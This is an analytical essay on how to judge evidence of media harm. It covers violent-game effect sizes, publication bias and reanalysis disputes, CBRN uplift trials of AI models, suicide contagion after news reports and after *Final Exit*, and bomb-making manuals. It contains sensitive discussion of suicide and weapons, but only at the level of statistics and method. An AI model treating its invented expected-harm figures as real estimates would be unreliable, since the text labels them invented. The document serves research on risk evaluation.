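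Defenders of small effects also rely on accumulation. Funder and Ozer argue that a correlation of .05 is very small for explaining a single event but may matter when the same influence acts repeatedly. They add that the estimate must be reliable, and Drummond and colleagues think this field's estimates are not. Drummond and colleagues also found slightly smaller effects in longer studies, whereas accumulation would suggest larger ones. That evidence is not decisive, because children have more time to change what they play during a longer study, which would weaken any link between their later behavior and the games they reported at the start.

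A tiny effect can do considerable harm across 50 million players, but only if it is real. Multiplying the estimate by the size of the population also multiplies any error in it. If bias accounts for all of a correlation of .06, using that correlation to calculate the additional assaults across a whole country will produce a large number when the true number is zero.

The harm also depends on what form the additional aggression takes. The same slight rise in the average questionnaire score might mean that millions of teenagers shout a little more, or that a few become dangerous while nearly all the others behave as before.

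### The comparison with smoking

Campaigners have often avoided this argument by comparing media violence with an established danger. In 2009 the American Academy of Pediatrics stated that the association between violent media and adolescent aggression was nearly as strong as the one between smoking and lung cancer. In *Smoke and mirrors*, Cliff (2026) traces the claim to a 2001 chart by Bushman and Anderson, which showed a correlation of about .4 for smoking and .3 for media violence.

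The two figures were a poor match. Cliff found that the smoking figure came from a 1950 study, among the earliest on the subject, and the media violence figure from a 1994 meta-analysis of television and antisocial behaviour. Bushman and Anderson's own meta-analysis of violent games, also from 2001, found only .19. The outcomes also differed, since doctors diagnose lung cancer consistently, while "aggression" could mean a noise blast or an answer on a questionnaire.

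The correlation for a yes-or-no outcome depends heavily on how common the outcome is among the people studied, so better figures would not make the comparison valid. *An Effect Size Primer* (Ferguson, 2009) uses the Salk polio vaccine trial as its example. Polio developed in 33 of about 200,000 vaccinated people and in 115 of a similar number of unvaccinated people. The risk was about three and a half times as high without the vaccine, yet the correlation between vaccination and polio was only .011. Even if the vaccine had prevented every case, the correlation would have been .017, because almost nobody in either group caught polio.

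The same thing happens with smoking. Ferguson cites an estimate that men who smoke are about 23 times as likely to develop lung cancer as men who do not. Suppose half of a population smokes, and 23 of every 10,000 smokers and 1 of every 10,000 non-smokers develop the disease in a given year. The correlation between smoking and lung cancer is then about .03, half of what Drummond's team found for video games. If a researcher instead recruited equal numbers of lung cancer patients and healthy people from that population, the correlation would be about .5, although smoking would be just as dangerous. No single correlation therefore describes the danger of smoking, including the 2025 estimate of .753 that Cliff cites as a better figure than .4.

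*Influence of Media Violence on Youth*, the 2003 review by Anderson, Berkowitz and colleagues, similarly describes correlations of .13 to .32 between media violence and severe violence as substantial compared with medical effects such as aspirin's effect on heart attacks. This comparison has the same flaw, because heart attacks are uncommon over the length of a trial, and taking a drug that prevents many of them can still have a tiny correlation with having one.

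Critics of media research can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a result just because its correlation is low. In a trial of circumcision among Kenyan men, which Ferguson also describes, 22 of 1,391 circumcised men later had HIV, compared with 47 of 1,393 in the control group. That difference converts to a correlation of about .058, almost the same as Drummond's estimate for games. The researchers considered this effect important enough to stop the trial and offer circumcision to the control group. They had assigned the men at random and used a blood test to detect a serious infection. Ferguson warns against treating a weakly validated measure of behaviour in the same way.

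### From a small shift to a rare act

People who worry about a small average effect are often thinking of rare acts of serious violence, and a small shift in an average can greatly change how often rare events happen. Suppose that aggression follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that people commit a serious assault if their aggression exceeds some threshold. Without violent games, one person in 100,000 would exceed it. Now suppose that the games make every player more aggressive by 0.12 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people vary, and researchers call a difference between groups in these units d. With equal numbers of players and non-players, a d of 0.12 corresponds to a correlation of about .06.

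On a normal curve, the one-in-100,000 threshold lies 4.265 standard deviations above the average. After the shift, it is only 4.145 above the players' new average, and about 1.7 players in 100,000 exceed it. In this example, an effect that Drummond's team would call too small to matter increases serious assaults by 70%. The table shows the same shift at four thresholds.

| Share above the threshold without games | People above it per million, without games | People above it per million, with games | Increase |
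|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 548,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 20 | 50,000 | 63,600 | 27% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,490 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 17 | 70% |

The rarest acts show the largest percentage increase but the smallest number of additional people. A writer could therefore make the same effect look alarming by quoting the 70% increase, or reassuring by quoting the seven additional people in a million.

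The arithmetic is correct, but the 70% assumes that aggression still follows a normal curve more than four standard deviations above the average. Many real quantities have more extreme cases than a normal curve predicts. If the number of people instead declined exponentially with rising aggression, falling by the same proportion at each step, the same shift would increase assaults by only 13%, or about one additional person in a million. Nobody can tell from existing studies which curve is closer to the truth, because the studies include almost no one that aggressive. Drummond's meta-analysis covers 21,000 young people, and there is only about a one-in-five chance that even one of them is above the threshold.

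The calculation also assumes that games affect everyone by the same amount. If they make mild people ruder and leave potential attackers unchanged, serious assaults do not increase. If they mostly affect a few people who are already close to violence, the increase could be far greater than 70%. An average effect of 0.12 is compatible with either case, so we cannot use a threshold for the average to decide whether the effect on serious violence is acceptable.

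### Putting the effect size to use

Someone deciding whether to restrict a game or an AI model needs more than an effect size. They also need to know how often the harm would happen anyway, how many people are exposed or attempt the harm, and how bad each case is.

For uplift, which concerns people who are already trying to do harm, the pieces fit together in a simple formula:

**Expected extra harm = number of attempts × baseline success rate × (risk ratio − 1) × severity**

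The baseline success rate is the share of attempts that would succeed without the model. A risk ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing to it. The product of the first three terms is the expected number of additional successes, and the severity is the damage each one does. The figures in the next table are invented.

| Misuse | Attempts per year | Baseline success rate | Risk ratio | Damage per success | Expected extra damage per year |
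|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting an epidemic | 2 | 0.1% | 1.2 | $1 trillion | $400 million |
| Running an online scam | 1,000,000 | 1% | 1.1 | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Hacking a vending machine | 40 | 5% | 10 | $300 | $5,400 |

Risk ratios alone don't show which attacks a tester should worry about most. The model makes attacks on vending machines ten times as likely to succeed, but few people attempt them and the damage is slight. It makes an attempt to start an epidemic only 20% more likely to succeed, but the expected damage is about 74,000 times that of the vending machine attacks. The risk ratio for the scam is smaller still, but the losses are substantial because a million people try it.

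Testers can estimate the risk ratio by comparing people who have a model with people who do not, but the other figures may be much less certain. If the true baseline for starting an epidemic is one success in 100,000 attempts instead of one in 1,000, the expected extra damage falls from $400 million to $4 million. Biological attacks are so rare that their record could hardly show which rate is correct. Raising the risk ratio from 1.2 to 1.4 would only double the expected extra damage. Measuring the risk ratio very precisely is therefore of limited use when nobody knows the baseline within a factor of 100.

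The formula also holds the number of attempts fixed, so it leaves out incitement. If the model led one more person each year to try to start an epidemic, that attempt would have a 0.12% chance of success and add $1.2 billion to the expected damage. This is three times as much as the model adds by helping the two people who would have tried anyway.

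## Selective publication and flexible analysis

The risk ratio in the formula for expected harm has to come from published studies. It will be too high if researchers publish only the trials in which a model helped people, and too low if a developer publishes only those in which its model made no difference. A result can also mislead even when every trial is published, because researchers can analyse the same data in several ways and report the version they prefer. Both problems are well documented in the dispute over violent games, where each side has spent years reanalysing the other's data.

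### How missing studies distort an average

Publication bias often arises because an experimenter who finds no significant difference between two games never writes the study up, or a journal rejects it. This distorts the average published effect more when studies are small. An experiment with 40 volunteers needs a correlation of about .31 to reach statistical significance, while one with 1,000 needs only about .06. Suppose the true effect of violent games on aggression is r = .08. If journals print only significant increases, every published 40-person experiment will show an effect of at least about .31, nearly four times the true one, even if each team did its work honestly.

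Unpublished studies can't be included in an average, but a funnel plot may show signs that they are missing. The plot shows each study as a dot, placed further right for a larger effect and higher for a larger sample. Chance scatters the results of small studies more widely than those of large ones, so a complete set of studies forms an upside-down funnel, roughly symmetrical about the true effect. If small studies with weak results go unpublished, the lower left of the funnel is empty. A lopsided funnel can also have causes other than selective publication. For example, a team that uses an especially gory game may correctly expect a large effect and therefore recruit fewer people.

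Trim-and-fill adjusts an average effect for asymmetry in a funnel plot. The analyst removes the most extreme small studies from the crowded side, finds the centre of the rest, then puts the removed studies back and adds an invented mirror image of each on the other side. The average of the real and invented studies is the corrected estimate. The method often corrects too little because journals select studies for statistical significance rather than for their position in the funnel.

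P-curve analyzes only the significant studies, without trying to reconstruct the missing ones. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05. If games had no effect, significant p-values would be spread evenly, with as many between .04 and .05 as between 0 and .01. A real effect produces more p-values near zero. Researchers who adjust their analysis until it just reaches significance produce a cluster just below .05. The analyst looks for the effect size that would best reproduce the observed pattern. This works well when all the studies measure about the same effect, but less well when the effects vary.

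### Correcting the 2010 meta-analysis

In 2017 Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder applied these methods to the 2010 meta-analysis in which Craig Anderson and colleagues had reported little sign of publication bias. For the experiments on aggressive behaviour that Anderson's team had rated most rigorous, the uncorrected average effect was r = .21. Trim-and-fill lowered it to .18 and p-curve to .08. Hilgard's team, which distrusted trim-and-fill, estimated that the true effect was between .02 and .15.

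In Hilgard's example of statistical power, reliably detecting an effect of .21 takes 140 people, and detecting one of .08 takes 960. About four in five of those rigorous experiments had fewer than 140 participants, too few to reliably detect even the larger effect. Hilgard had concluded at a conference the year before, in *The Overestimation of Violent-Video-Game Effects in Experiments* (2016), that a single experiment could not be expected to detect effects as small as some of the corrected ones.

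Anderson's team found larger effects in the experiments it rated most rigorous, and took this as a sign that better methods reveal the effect more clearly. Hilgard's team noticed that selecting for rigour had removed nearly all the nonsignificant results, leaving a very lopsided funnel plot. Drummond's team later rated longitudinal studies for quality and found smaller effects in the better ones. Anderson's and Drummond's teams rated different kinds of study, so both patterns could be real. But both rated studies whose results were already published, and judging quality at that stage is one more choice that can favour a preferred answer.

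Hilgard and his co-authors criticized only the short-term experiments. They accepted the survey evidence that people who play more violent games report more aggression, and they found too few longitudinal studies to estimate the bias in those.

Sven Kepes, a specialist in research methods, replied with Bushman and Anderson in the same journal. In *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern* (2017), they acknowledged that selective publishing seemed to have damaged knowledge of the subject. They removed outlying studies, tried another version of trim-and-fill, averaged the five most precise studies and used a model based on an assumed probability that journals would print a nonsignificant result. Many of these estimates stayed close to the original, so they judged that the experiments had overstated the effect only modestly.

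Hilgard answered that most of these methods would leave some bias in place. The five most precise studies could still have been selectively published, and the publication model used assumed probabilities of publication instead of estimating them from the data. Mathur and VanderWeele estimated these probabilities in a model that also let the true effect differ from study to study, and obtained a corrected average of .14 for the whole 2010 collection. That figure includes the surveys, so it does not contradict a much lower average for the experiments alone.

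The exchange showed that some publication bias existed, which Anderson's team had doubted in 2010, but it could not show how much. Each correction depends on a guess about why studies went missing, and the published studies contain too little information to check that guess. A better remedy is to run new experiments and publish them whatever the result. Hilgard and four co-authors published one such experiment in 2019, which the Association for Psychological Science reported under the title *Study Finds No Evidence That More Violent, Difficult Video Games Spur Aggression*.

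### One dataset, several answers

Publishing every study would not remove the problem of flexible analysis. *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) describes three papers that used the same survey of young people in Singapore. The survey had eight questions about game content. The first paper combined three of them into a score for violent gaming. One of the three asked how often players help each other, and more helping lowered the score. The second paper used four questions, including two that the first had not used, and made separate scores for violent and non-violent content. The third used four questions without identifying them.

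Each choice may have had a good reason, but eight questions can form 255 different combinations before any weighting, and the noise blast offers at least as much freedom in measuring the other variable in the correlation. Even an honest researcher can benefit from this freedom, because someone who expects an effect will stop looking for mistakes when it appears and keep looking when it does not.

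Przybylski and Weinstein gave up that freedom by writing a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews and accepts before the results are known. This commits the researchers to one analysis and the journal to publishing the result even if it is null. They asked 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15 to name the three games they had played most in the past month and how long they had spent on each. A coder who did not know the study's purpose checked whether each game carried the European ratings system's violence badge. A parent or other carer rated the teenager's aggressive behaviour, partly because some teenagers exaggerate everything in surveys for fun, which can create a correlation between any two kinds of reported bad behaviour.

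After adjusting for sex and for how aggressive the teenagers considered themselves, the researchers found a correlation of .01 (confidence interval -.08 to .10) between violent gaming and the carers' ratings. They found no tipping point beyond which heavy play went with more aggression. They had decided in advance to compare their result with .21, the average correlation in 37 earlier surveys, and the interval clearly excludes that figure.

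However, the interval includes the correlations that Drummond's team (.059) and Prescott's team (.078) estimated from longitudinal studies. A study of this size had less than a 50% chance of detecting a correlation of .059. The registered report is therefore good evidence against a large association but almost no evidence against a small one.

It also gives an example of the temptation to report selectively, which its registered plan was designed to remove. Carers gave higher aggression ratings to teenagers who agreed that they spent a lot of time playing video games, with a correlation of .25. The teenagers were asked this only to check the other measures of play. Przybylski and Weinstein observe that without a registered plan, they could have made that correlation the centre of their paper.

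They also published their data, and researchers on the other side of the dispute used it. Miles-Novelo (2022), in *Media effects research*, a dissertation at Iowa State University, found the positive link again after gathering new ratings of how violent the games were and removing what he considered excessive statistical controls. *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reaches the same conclusion through a similar reanalysis and attributes the original null result to poor measures and inappropriate statistics.

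The complaint about controls is a serious one. Researchers studying whether fried food makes people heavier would find little effect if they adjusted for waist size, because waist size already reflects most of the weight gained. Similarly, if violent games make teenagers more aggressive, the teenagers' descriptions of themselves will reflect this, and adjusting for those descriptions removes part of the effect. But if aggressive teenagers simply prefer violent games, the same adjustment removes a bias. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish these two cases, so it cannot show whether the control belongs in the analysis.

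The published correlation between violent gaming and the carers' ratings was .078 with no adjustment. Adjusting only for sex would leave about .065. Without the disputed controls, the association is therefore about a third as large as the .21 that earlier surveys had found.

The case for recoding the games is harder to judge. A badge that a game either has or lacks is crude, and a detailed rating may well be better. Przybylski and Weinstein had also tried a finer scale based on age ratings, which showed no link with the controls in place. The people who designed the new ratings knew that the old ones had produced a null result, so their analysis cannot count as a test fixed in advance. A fair test would apply the new ratings to a new group of teenagers, with the controls agreed beforehand.

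### The Czech data

A similar exchange took place in 2026 over Lacko, Machackova and Smahel's study of Czech adolescents, who were about 11 when it began and answered questions every six months for two years. The study separated two questions that an ordinary correlation mixes together. The between-person question is whether children who generally play more violent games are generally more aggressive. The within-person question is whether a child who plays more violent games than usual later becomes more aggressive than usual. A troubled home that affects a child throughout the study can create the first pattern but not the second, so the second bears more directly on cause.

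Lacko's team had found no significant effect on aggression. In *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* (2026), Teng and Bushman reanalysed the public data and raised six objections, including doubtful measures, too much missing data and too many variables in one model. They found a strong positive association between persons, meaning that children who played more violent games than others tended to be more aggressive. Within persons, children were somewhat less aggressive after playing more violent games than usual. Such play also predicted a later fall in a child's understanding of other people's feelings, which is consistent with the General Aggression Model.

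Lacko and colleagues responded by repeating the analysis in many ways. A central disagreement was how to score a child who named several games. They had used the score of the most violent game. Adding the scores would rate a child who plays three mild games, scored 1, 2 and 2, above a child who plays a single game scored 4. Averaging would rate a child who plays two extremely violent games and one mild one, scored 5, 5 and 1, below the child with the single game scored 4. Lacko and colleagues conceded that some results changed with the method but found that none consistently supported the General Aggression Model.

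Lacko and colleagues also found what looks like a mistake in Teng and Bushman's data file. One participant's games had scores of 2, 4 and 3, which average 3, but the file gave 4. Across all participants, the file's scores correlated at .88 with the correct averages. Teng and Bushman had not shared the code that produced the scores, so nobody else could trace the cause. Replacing the original method with these scores switched 9 of about 105 estimated effects between significant and nonsignificant, while correctly calculated alternatives switched 4 or 5. The fall in understanding disappeared when Lacko and colleagues assumed that effects were equally strong in every six-month interval, an assumption that they say Teng and Bushman's own criteria favoured.

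Open data settled more here than in most of this dispute, since anyone can check a calculation such as the average of 2, 4 and 3. Lacko's team admitted that a typing error had reversed the wording of four hypotheses. More importantly, neither team found that children became more aggressive after playing more violent games than usual. The teams still disagree about what that means. Teng and Bushman argue that the children were already partway through a long process when the study began, so the damage from earlier years appears as a stable difference between children. Lacko and colleagues reply that, if so, older participants should show different patterns from younger ones, and that neither analysis found this.

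They then criticize the theory itself. Teng and Bushman treated the positive association as support for the General Aggression Model and explained the lack of change by saying that the change had happened earlier. The pair suggested that the negative association fitted catharsis, the idea that people can let off aggression harmlessly, although Bushman has argued against that idea for years. If a rise, a fall and no change are all compatible with the model, no result can count against it.

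This objection applies more strongly to how the model's defenders responded than to the model as first stated. The claims that violent scenes make aggression more likely soon afterwards and that habits build up with repetition are both testable. Even the idea that the damage occurs before the age of 11 could be tested with younger children. But the defenders have left the size of the effect open, and they have not said in advance how much exposure should produce it or at what age.

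People who argue about AI models can also explain away results they dislike. If a trial finds that a model did not help novices, a worried researcher can say that the volunteers asked poor questions or that the next model will be better. A sceptic can dismiss a trial that found the model did help by saying that the task was unrealistic. Either objection may be correct, but if the person making it doesn't name a trial that would count against their opinion, they can keep that opinion whatever the results.

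### How uplift trials are reported

Research on uplift is recent, and the studies fit in one table. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven studies of whether models help people plan or carry out work relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The last is the paper's own test of an unreleased Amazon model. The details below come from that list.

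| Year | Who ran it | Size | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Researchers, as a classroom exercise | About 3 groups | Description only |
| 2024 | RAND Corporation, a research institute | 15 teams | Significance tests |
| 2024 | OpenAI | 100 people | Significance tests |
| 2024 | Anthropic | 30 people | Not specified |
| 2025 | Anthropic | 8 people | None reported |
| 2025 | Other researchers | 10 people | Passes and failures only |
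| 2025 | Anthropic | 8 to 10 people per group | Ratios only |
| 2025 | Amazon | 3 experts scoring 120 prompts | Description only |
| 2026 | Other researchers | 57 people | Statistical models |
| 2026 | Other researchers | 153 people | Statistical models, with a registered plan |
| 2026 | Amazon | 527 people | Significance tests |

Developers ran six of the eleven, each testing its own models. Only five used statistics that could distinguish an effect from chance. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, sets out what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological tests. Gupta and colleagues note that when STREAM's creators checked published model reports, none met the standard.

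Even specialists can have trouble establishing what other researchers did. Gupta and colleagues describe OpenAI's evaluation in their text as a qualitative exercise without a control group or randomization, but their table lists it as a randomized controlled trial with 100 participants and corrected significance tests.

Four of the studies had roughly ten people per group or fewer. A trial with ten people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which means the average person with the model does better than about 90% of those without it. Trials that record only success or failure need still more people. Such a trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%.

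Small studies inflated the published effect of violent games because researchers wanted a significant result and journals preferred one. A developer that tests its own model for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find no significant effect. Smaller trials are less likely to detect real uplift, so if the developer treats "no significant uplift" as a pass, a smaller trial is easier to pass. The published record can therefore become too reassuring even if no one hides a study or alters an analysis.

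The choice of statistical standard has a similar effect. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta, which accepted p-values below .1 in research on benefits to users' well-being. Later studies with outside academics examined possible harms around the 2020 American election and corrected for the number of outcomes tested. People who left Facebook cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of .015. The correction raised the p-value to .076, and the researchers reported no significant effect, although the result would have met the standard used in the well-being research.

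Such a correction is good practice, since a researcher who tests enough outcomes will eventually find an effect by chance. But it also makes real effects easier to miss. Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if a score improves significantly after correction and by at least a tenth of its scale, both when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise one. Suppose a team compares 45 people who have a model with 90 who do not, roughly the group sizes in each part of the Amazon study, on 50 scores. The correction raises the smallest difference that the team has an 80% chance of detecting from about 0.5 to 0.75 standard deviations. Gupta and colleagues' rule is defensible for announcing that a model is dangerous, but failing to meet it is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

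### Results that never appear

A developer can also keep a whole trial private. Meta stated in 2025 that it had run an uplift trial with novices for its Llama 4 models, but published no results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that technology companies' researchers generally sign confidentiality agreements and need permission to publish. They add that a company can test designs in private until one produces a favorable result, then publicly register that design. A registered plan limits what researchers can do with a trial's data, but it doesn't show how many trials came before it.

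AI developers have a better reason for secrecy than game companies did. If a trial shows exactly where a model helped novices past a difficult step in making a pathogen, publishing the details could help others past it too. That justifies withholding the protocols and transcripts, but not the number of participants, the size of the difference or the confidence interval, which would not help anyone make a weapon. Amazon's team published its group sizes, its rules and many of its scores for each type of weapon.

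Most of the available cases of incitement come from the news, which selects them in another way. If a man attacks a colleague after months of conversation with a chatbot, reporters and lawyers will read the conversations. Nobody reads the chats of the many users who had similar conversations and hurt no one, or of someone a chatbot talked out of an attack. These cases can show that incitement is possible and suggest how it happens, but they can't be used to estimate a rate because they leave out nearly everyone who had similar conversations.

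Results can also be outdated by the time they are published. The RAND study tested models from the summer of 2023 and appeared in 2024. The trial with 153 participants used models from the middle of 2025 and appeared in 2026. Another laboratory can repeat a video game experiment ten years later with the same game, but a developer may have replaced a model before the first study of it comes out. A null result then applies to a model few people still use. Amazon's participants used an unreleased model under a false name. The company changed that model in response to the findings and reports that it no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested. Outsiders cannot repeat the first test unless Amazon gives them the earlier version.

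### Whose interests distort the evidence

Researchers on both sides of the games dispute suspect their opponents' motives. Defenders of the effect accuse the entertainment industry of paying to spread doubt, as tobacco companies did, and Miles-Novelo's dissertation cites papers suggesting that most failed replications come from "one small group of scholars". That description could also fit the effect's defenders. Anderson was among the advisers on the dissertation, and Bushman helped write both the reply to Hilgard and the reanalysis of the Czech data. Ferguson has a similar place among the sceptics. Researchers who have defended a position for twenty years have strong reasons besides money to keep defending it.

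This doesn't show who is right, but it does affect how much an unexplained choice should count. The incorrect averages and the missing code are reasons to doubt part of the Czech reanalysis, whoever wrote it, but Bushman's record is no reason to reject it.

Funding can bias a field even if every researcher in it is honest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how a company can choose, from scientists with varied views, those whose views already suit it, and fund them without interfering in their work. These scientists then publish more and gain influence, and the average published result moves in the company's favour. Such a company could pay for sincere research on how users' own attitudes cause harm, but never for research on its product.

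In research on AI models, these pressures push in different directions. A developer that wants to release a model benefits from a finding of little uplift, but it may also benefit from a finding of large uplift, which could make its models look powerful or support strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Safety researchers receive money and attention because people think the danger could be serious, although some work for developers and depend on them for access. Critics have reason to welcome null results if they consider AI overrated, or alarming results if they consider the companies reckless. When correcting the published average, we therefore cannot assume that it is too high or too low, whereas for the experiments on games we can reasonably assume that it is too high.

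A funnel plot would be little help. Only about half of the eleven studies report the statistics needed to place them on it, and they measured different things, from answers to biology questions to work at a laboratory bench. Most of the small trials were also early and tested weaker models. If the larger, later trials found more uplift, that might be because the models had improved, and this could hide a bias towards publishing striking results from small studies. A symmetrical plot would not be reassuring either, since developers holding back alarming results and academics holding back dull ones could leave gaps on both sides. Medical researchers deal with missing trials by listing each trial in a public register before it begins. A similar register for uplift trials would let outsiders at least count those whose results never appeared.

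## Content that supplies a motive and content that supplies the means

Even a complete and unbiased set of studies on violent games would mostly measure whether violent entertainment makes people more willing to hurt others. Critics accused games of giving players a motive for violence or weakening their inhibitions. Few researchers asked whether players learned to do anything they could not do before. Instructions can do harm by teaching people new skills. For example, a guide to opening locks can help a burglar get into more houses without changing his motives.

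Content that supplies a motive causes harm by changing somebody who would otherwise have done nothing, while content that supplies the means only has to reach somebody who already wants to act. Suppose a psychologist gives a bomb-making manual to 500 students and a gardening manual to another 500, then has them all send noise blasts to an imaginary opponent. The two groups would probably choose about the same volume. That would be no evidence that the bomb-making manual is safe, because the danger comes from the rare reader who is already planning a bombing.

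One text can supply both a motive and the means. A man who resents his employer may not consider sabotage until he learns how easy it would be. In the formula for expected harm, a motive increases the number of attempts, while the means increase the share that succeed or the damage each one does. These effects multiply, so content that doubles both the attempts and the success rate quadruples the number of successes.

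### What makes an output actionable

An output is actionable if it tells a person how to do a specific thing in a form they can use directly. How actionable it is depends on whether it is specific, complete, correct and suited to the person's situation. For a man who wants to steal his neighbours' passwords, a specific answer describes a particular program, not just the general fact that many people choose weak passwords. A complete answer includes every step he could not work out for himself. If the answer is correct, the program runs. If the answer suits his situation, the program runs on his computer, works against his neighbours' devices and requires no more skill than he has.

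Completeness and fit depend on the reader, so the same page can be actionable for one person and useless to another. The table applies the definition to four hard cases.

| Case | Specific? | Complete? | Correct? | Suited to the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thriller with one accurate technique | Yes, for that technique | Rarely | In part, but readers can't tell which part | No |
| A chemistry textbook | Seldom about a harmful act | For a trained reader | Usually | No |
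| A bomb manual | Yes | Often meant to be | It varies | Only to a reader the writer imagined |
| A conversation that corrects someone's mistakes | Yes | The person can ask for whatever is missing | It varies, but failed attempts expose errors | Yes |

A text's genre is a poor guide to whether it supplies a motive or the means. In a report to Congress on bomb-making information, the US Department of Justice (1997) describes a suspect in Topeka, Kansas, who admitted building his devices from a Reader's Digest article, a true crime story about the hunt for a man who had murdered a judge. Another bomber used a Marine Corps training manual. Neither publisher meant to help a criminal, but each had printed enough detail for one reader to use.

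Some texts that look like instructions do not work. In 1996 a member of an internet discussion group complained that he had followed a recipe for an explosive and nearly lost his arms. The same year, two boys aged 11 and 14 were badly burned in a Massachusetts kitchen while following instructions they found online. Faulty or incomplete instructions can therefore injure the person who tries them, even when they are of little use to an attacker.

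The man in the discussion group got only mockery in reply. A patient expert could have asked what he had done and found the mistake, and a chatbot can do the same for anyone who asks. This is the hardest case for the definition, because the decisive message may look trivial. "Line 40 is missing a bracket" may be all the man needs to make his password-stealing program work, but a tester who rates each message separately would pass it as harmless. To judge whether it is actionable, the tester has to read the whole conversation and know what the man already had.

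### Suicide after news reports and fiction

The best evidence on media that offer a model for an act comes from research on suicide, where researchers can count deaths instead of relying on a proxy. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, combined studies that compared suicides before and after news reports. After the media reported a celebrity's suicide, suicides rose by 13% (rate ratio 1.13, confidence interval 1.08 to 1.18). When the reports named the method, suicides by that method rose by 30% (rate ratio 1.30, confidence interval 1.18 to 1.44).

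The first of these figures covers all suicides, so it cannot reflect only a change of method and is evidence of additional deaths, at least in the short term. The studies followed the population for two months at most, so some of these people might have died by suicide later anyway. The reviewers also found signs of publication bias, and the studies were observational because researchers cannot assign celebrity deaths at random.

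The 30% figure probably isn't mainly an effect of information about means. The reviewers excluded studies of newly emerging methods that had been rare before the reports, so most readers would already have known of the methods in the remaining studies. The reports more likely brought a method to mind, or led vulnerable people to identify with the person who had died.

For general reporting on suicide, the rate ratio was 1.002 for each additional article, with an interval from 0.997 to 1.008, while the celebrity figure covers all the coverage of a death. If each of 50 additional articles raised suicides by 0.2%, the total would rise by about 10%, though the interval is also compatible with a fall. General reporting includes stories about people who got help and recovered, which may protect some readers, so an average over all articles could hide effects in both directions.

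Researchers disagree more about fiction. Ferguson, the sceptic about violent games, reviewed the research on suicide in fiction and found no evidence of contagion (Stetson University, *Psychology Professor*, 2018). Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues object in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (2021) that he combined experiments with population studies, combined suicides with symptoms of depression, and left out several important studies. Counting only deaths, they found an 18% increase in suicides (confidence interval 9% to 27%).

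That estimate rests on two studies, one American and one Canadian, of the same Netflix series, *13 Reasons Why*. The reviewers judged the four studies of other programmes too weak for the main analysis. Their result is a reason to worry about that series, which presented seeking help as futile, but it cannot establish what fiction does in general. VanderWeele, Mathur and Chen, in *Media portrayals and public health implications for suicide and other behaviors*, call the evidence on media portrayals mixed, which seems right for fiction, though the evidence on celebrity deaths is considerably stronger.

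### Suicide after published instructions

A few studies come closer to isolating the effect of supplying the means. In 1991 the Hemlock Society, which campaigned for voluntary euthanasia, published *Final Exit*, a best-seller that recommended particular methods of suicide to people with terminal illnesses. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993) compared suicides in New York City before and after publication. Over the following year, suicides by a method from the book rose substantially, while suicides by other methods and the overall rate did not change significantly. The researchers again counted actual deaths, and the obvious interpretation is that the book changed the method some people used but not the number who died by suicide.

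A national study in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* (1994) found a similar pattern. Between 1990 and 1991, suicides by one of the book's methods rose from 334 to 437, and those by another rose from 3,143 to 3,314. The national total did not change. The researchers concluded that their data supported the idea that the book influenced the choice of method but could not prove it.

The unchanged total does not rule out the possibility that the book caused additional deaths. The two increases add up to 274 deaths, in a country that had roughly 31,000 suicides a year. Even if all 274 had been additional deaths, the total would have risen by less than 1%, which ordinary yearly variation could easily hide. The national figures are good evidence that the methods became more common after the book appeared, but they cannot show whether its readers would have died anyway.

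The effect on the overall suicide rate is easier to see when the change in methods is larger. In *Suicide epidemics*, Thomas, Chang and Gunnell (2011) examined three periods in which a new method spread, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan. Counting men and women separately in each period, the overall suicide rate rose in five of the six groups, by between 23% and 71%. Among men in England and Wales between 1919 and 1935, suicides by the new method rose by 7.4 per 100,000, while suicides by all other methods fell by only 0.9. If men had only been switching methods, the two changes would have been about equal.

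However, the overall suicide rate among women in England and Wales fell by 46% between 1975 and 1992, while a new method was spreading. In Taiwan, suicides had been increasing for years before the new method appeared, and a recession may explain part of the later rise. The study also tracked how methods spread, but not how people learned of them. Its findings make it hard to defend the assumption that people only ever switch methods, but they do not show that *Final Exit* added deaths.

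A study of newspaper reports in Taiwan provides part of the missing connection. In the early years of the new method, each report of a suicide by it was associated with a 16% increase in such deaths the next day, while reports of other methods had no such association. Newspapers later covered the method less, but deaths by it remained frequent. Information may have the most effect when it is new, and withdrawing it once it is widely known may achieve little. The celebrity studies are evidence against a general rule, since they found increases in suicides by methods that were already familiar.

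### Bomb-making manuals

The Justice Department's report shows how much instruction was available before chatbots existed. Department staff found at least 50 publications in the Library of Congress that were largely about making bombs or similar weapons, and a single website that listed more than 110 texts. Between 1985 and June 1996, federal investigators looking into at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered instructions that suspects had taken from the internet.

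These were real crimes, so the outcome was actual harm. It is much less clear whether the instructions added to that harm. Finding a manual in a bomber's house suggests that he used it, but without it he might have found another, chosen a different weapon or given up. Even if the manual only changed his choice of weapon, it could have added harm, since a bomb may kill more people in a single attack than a knife.

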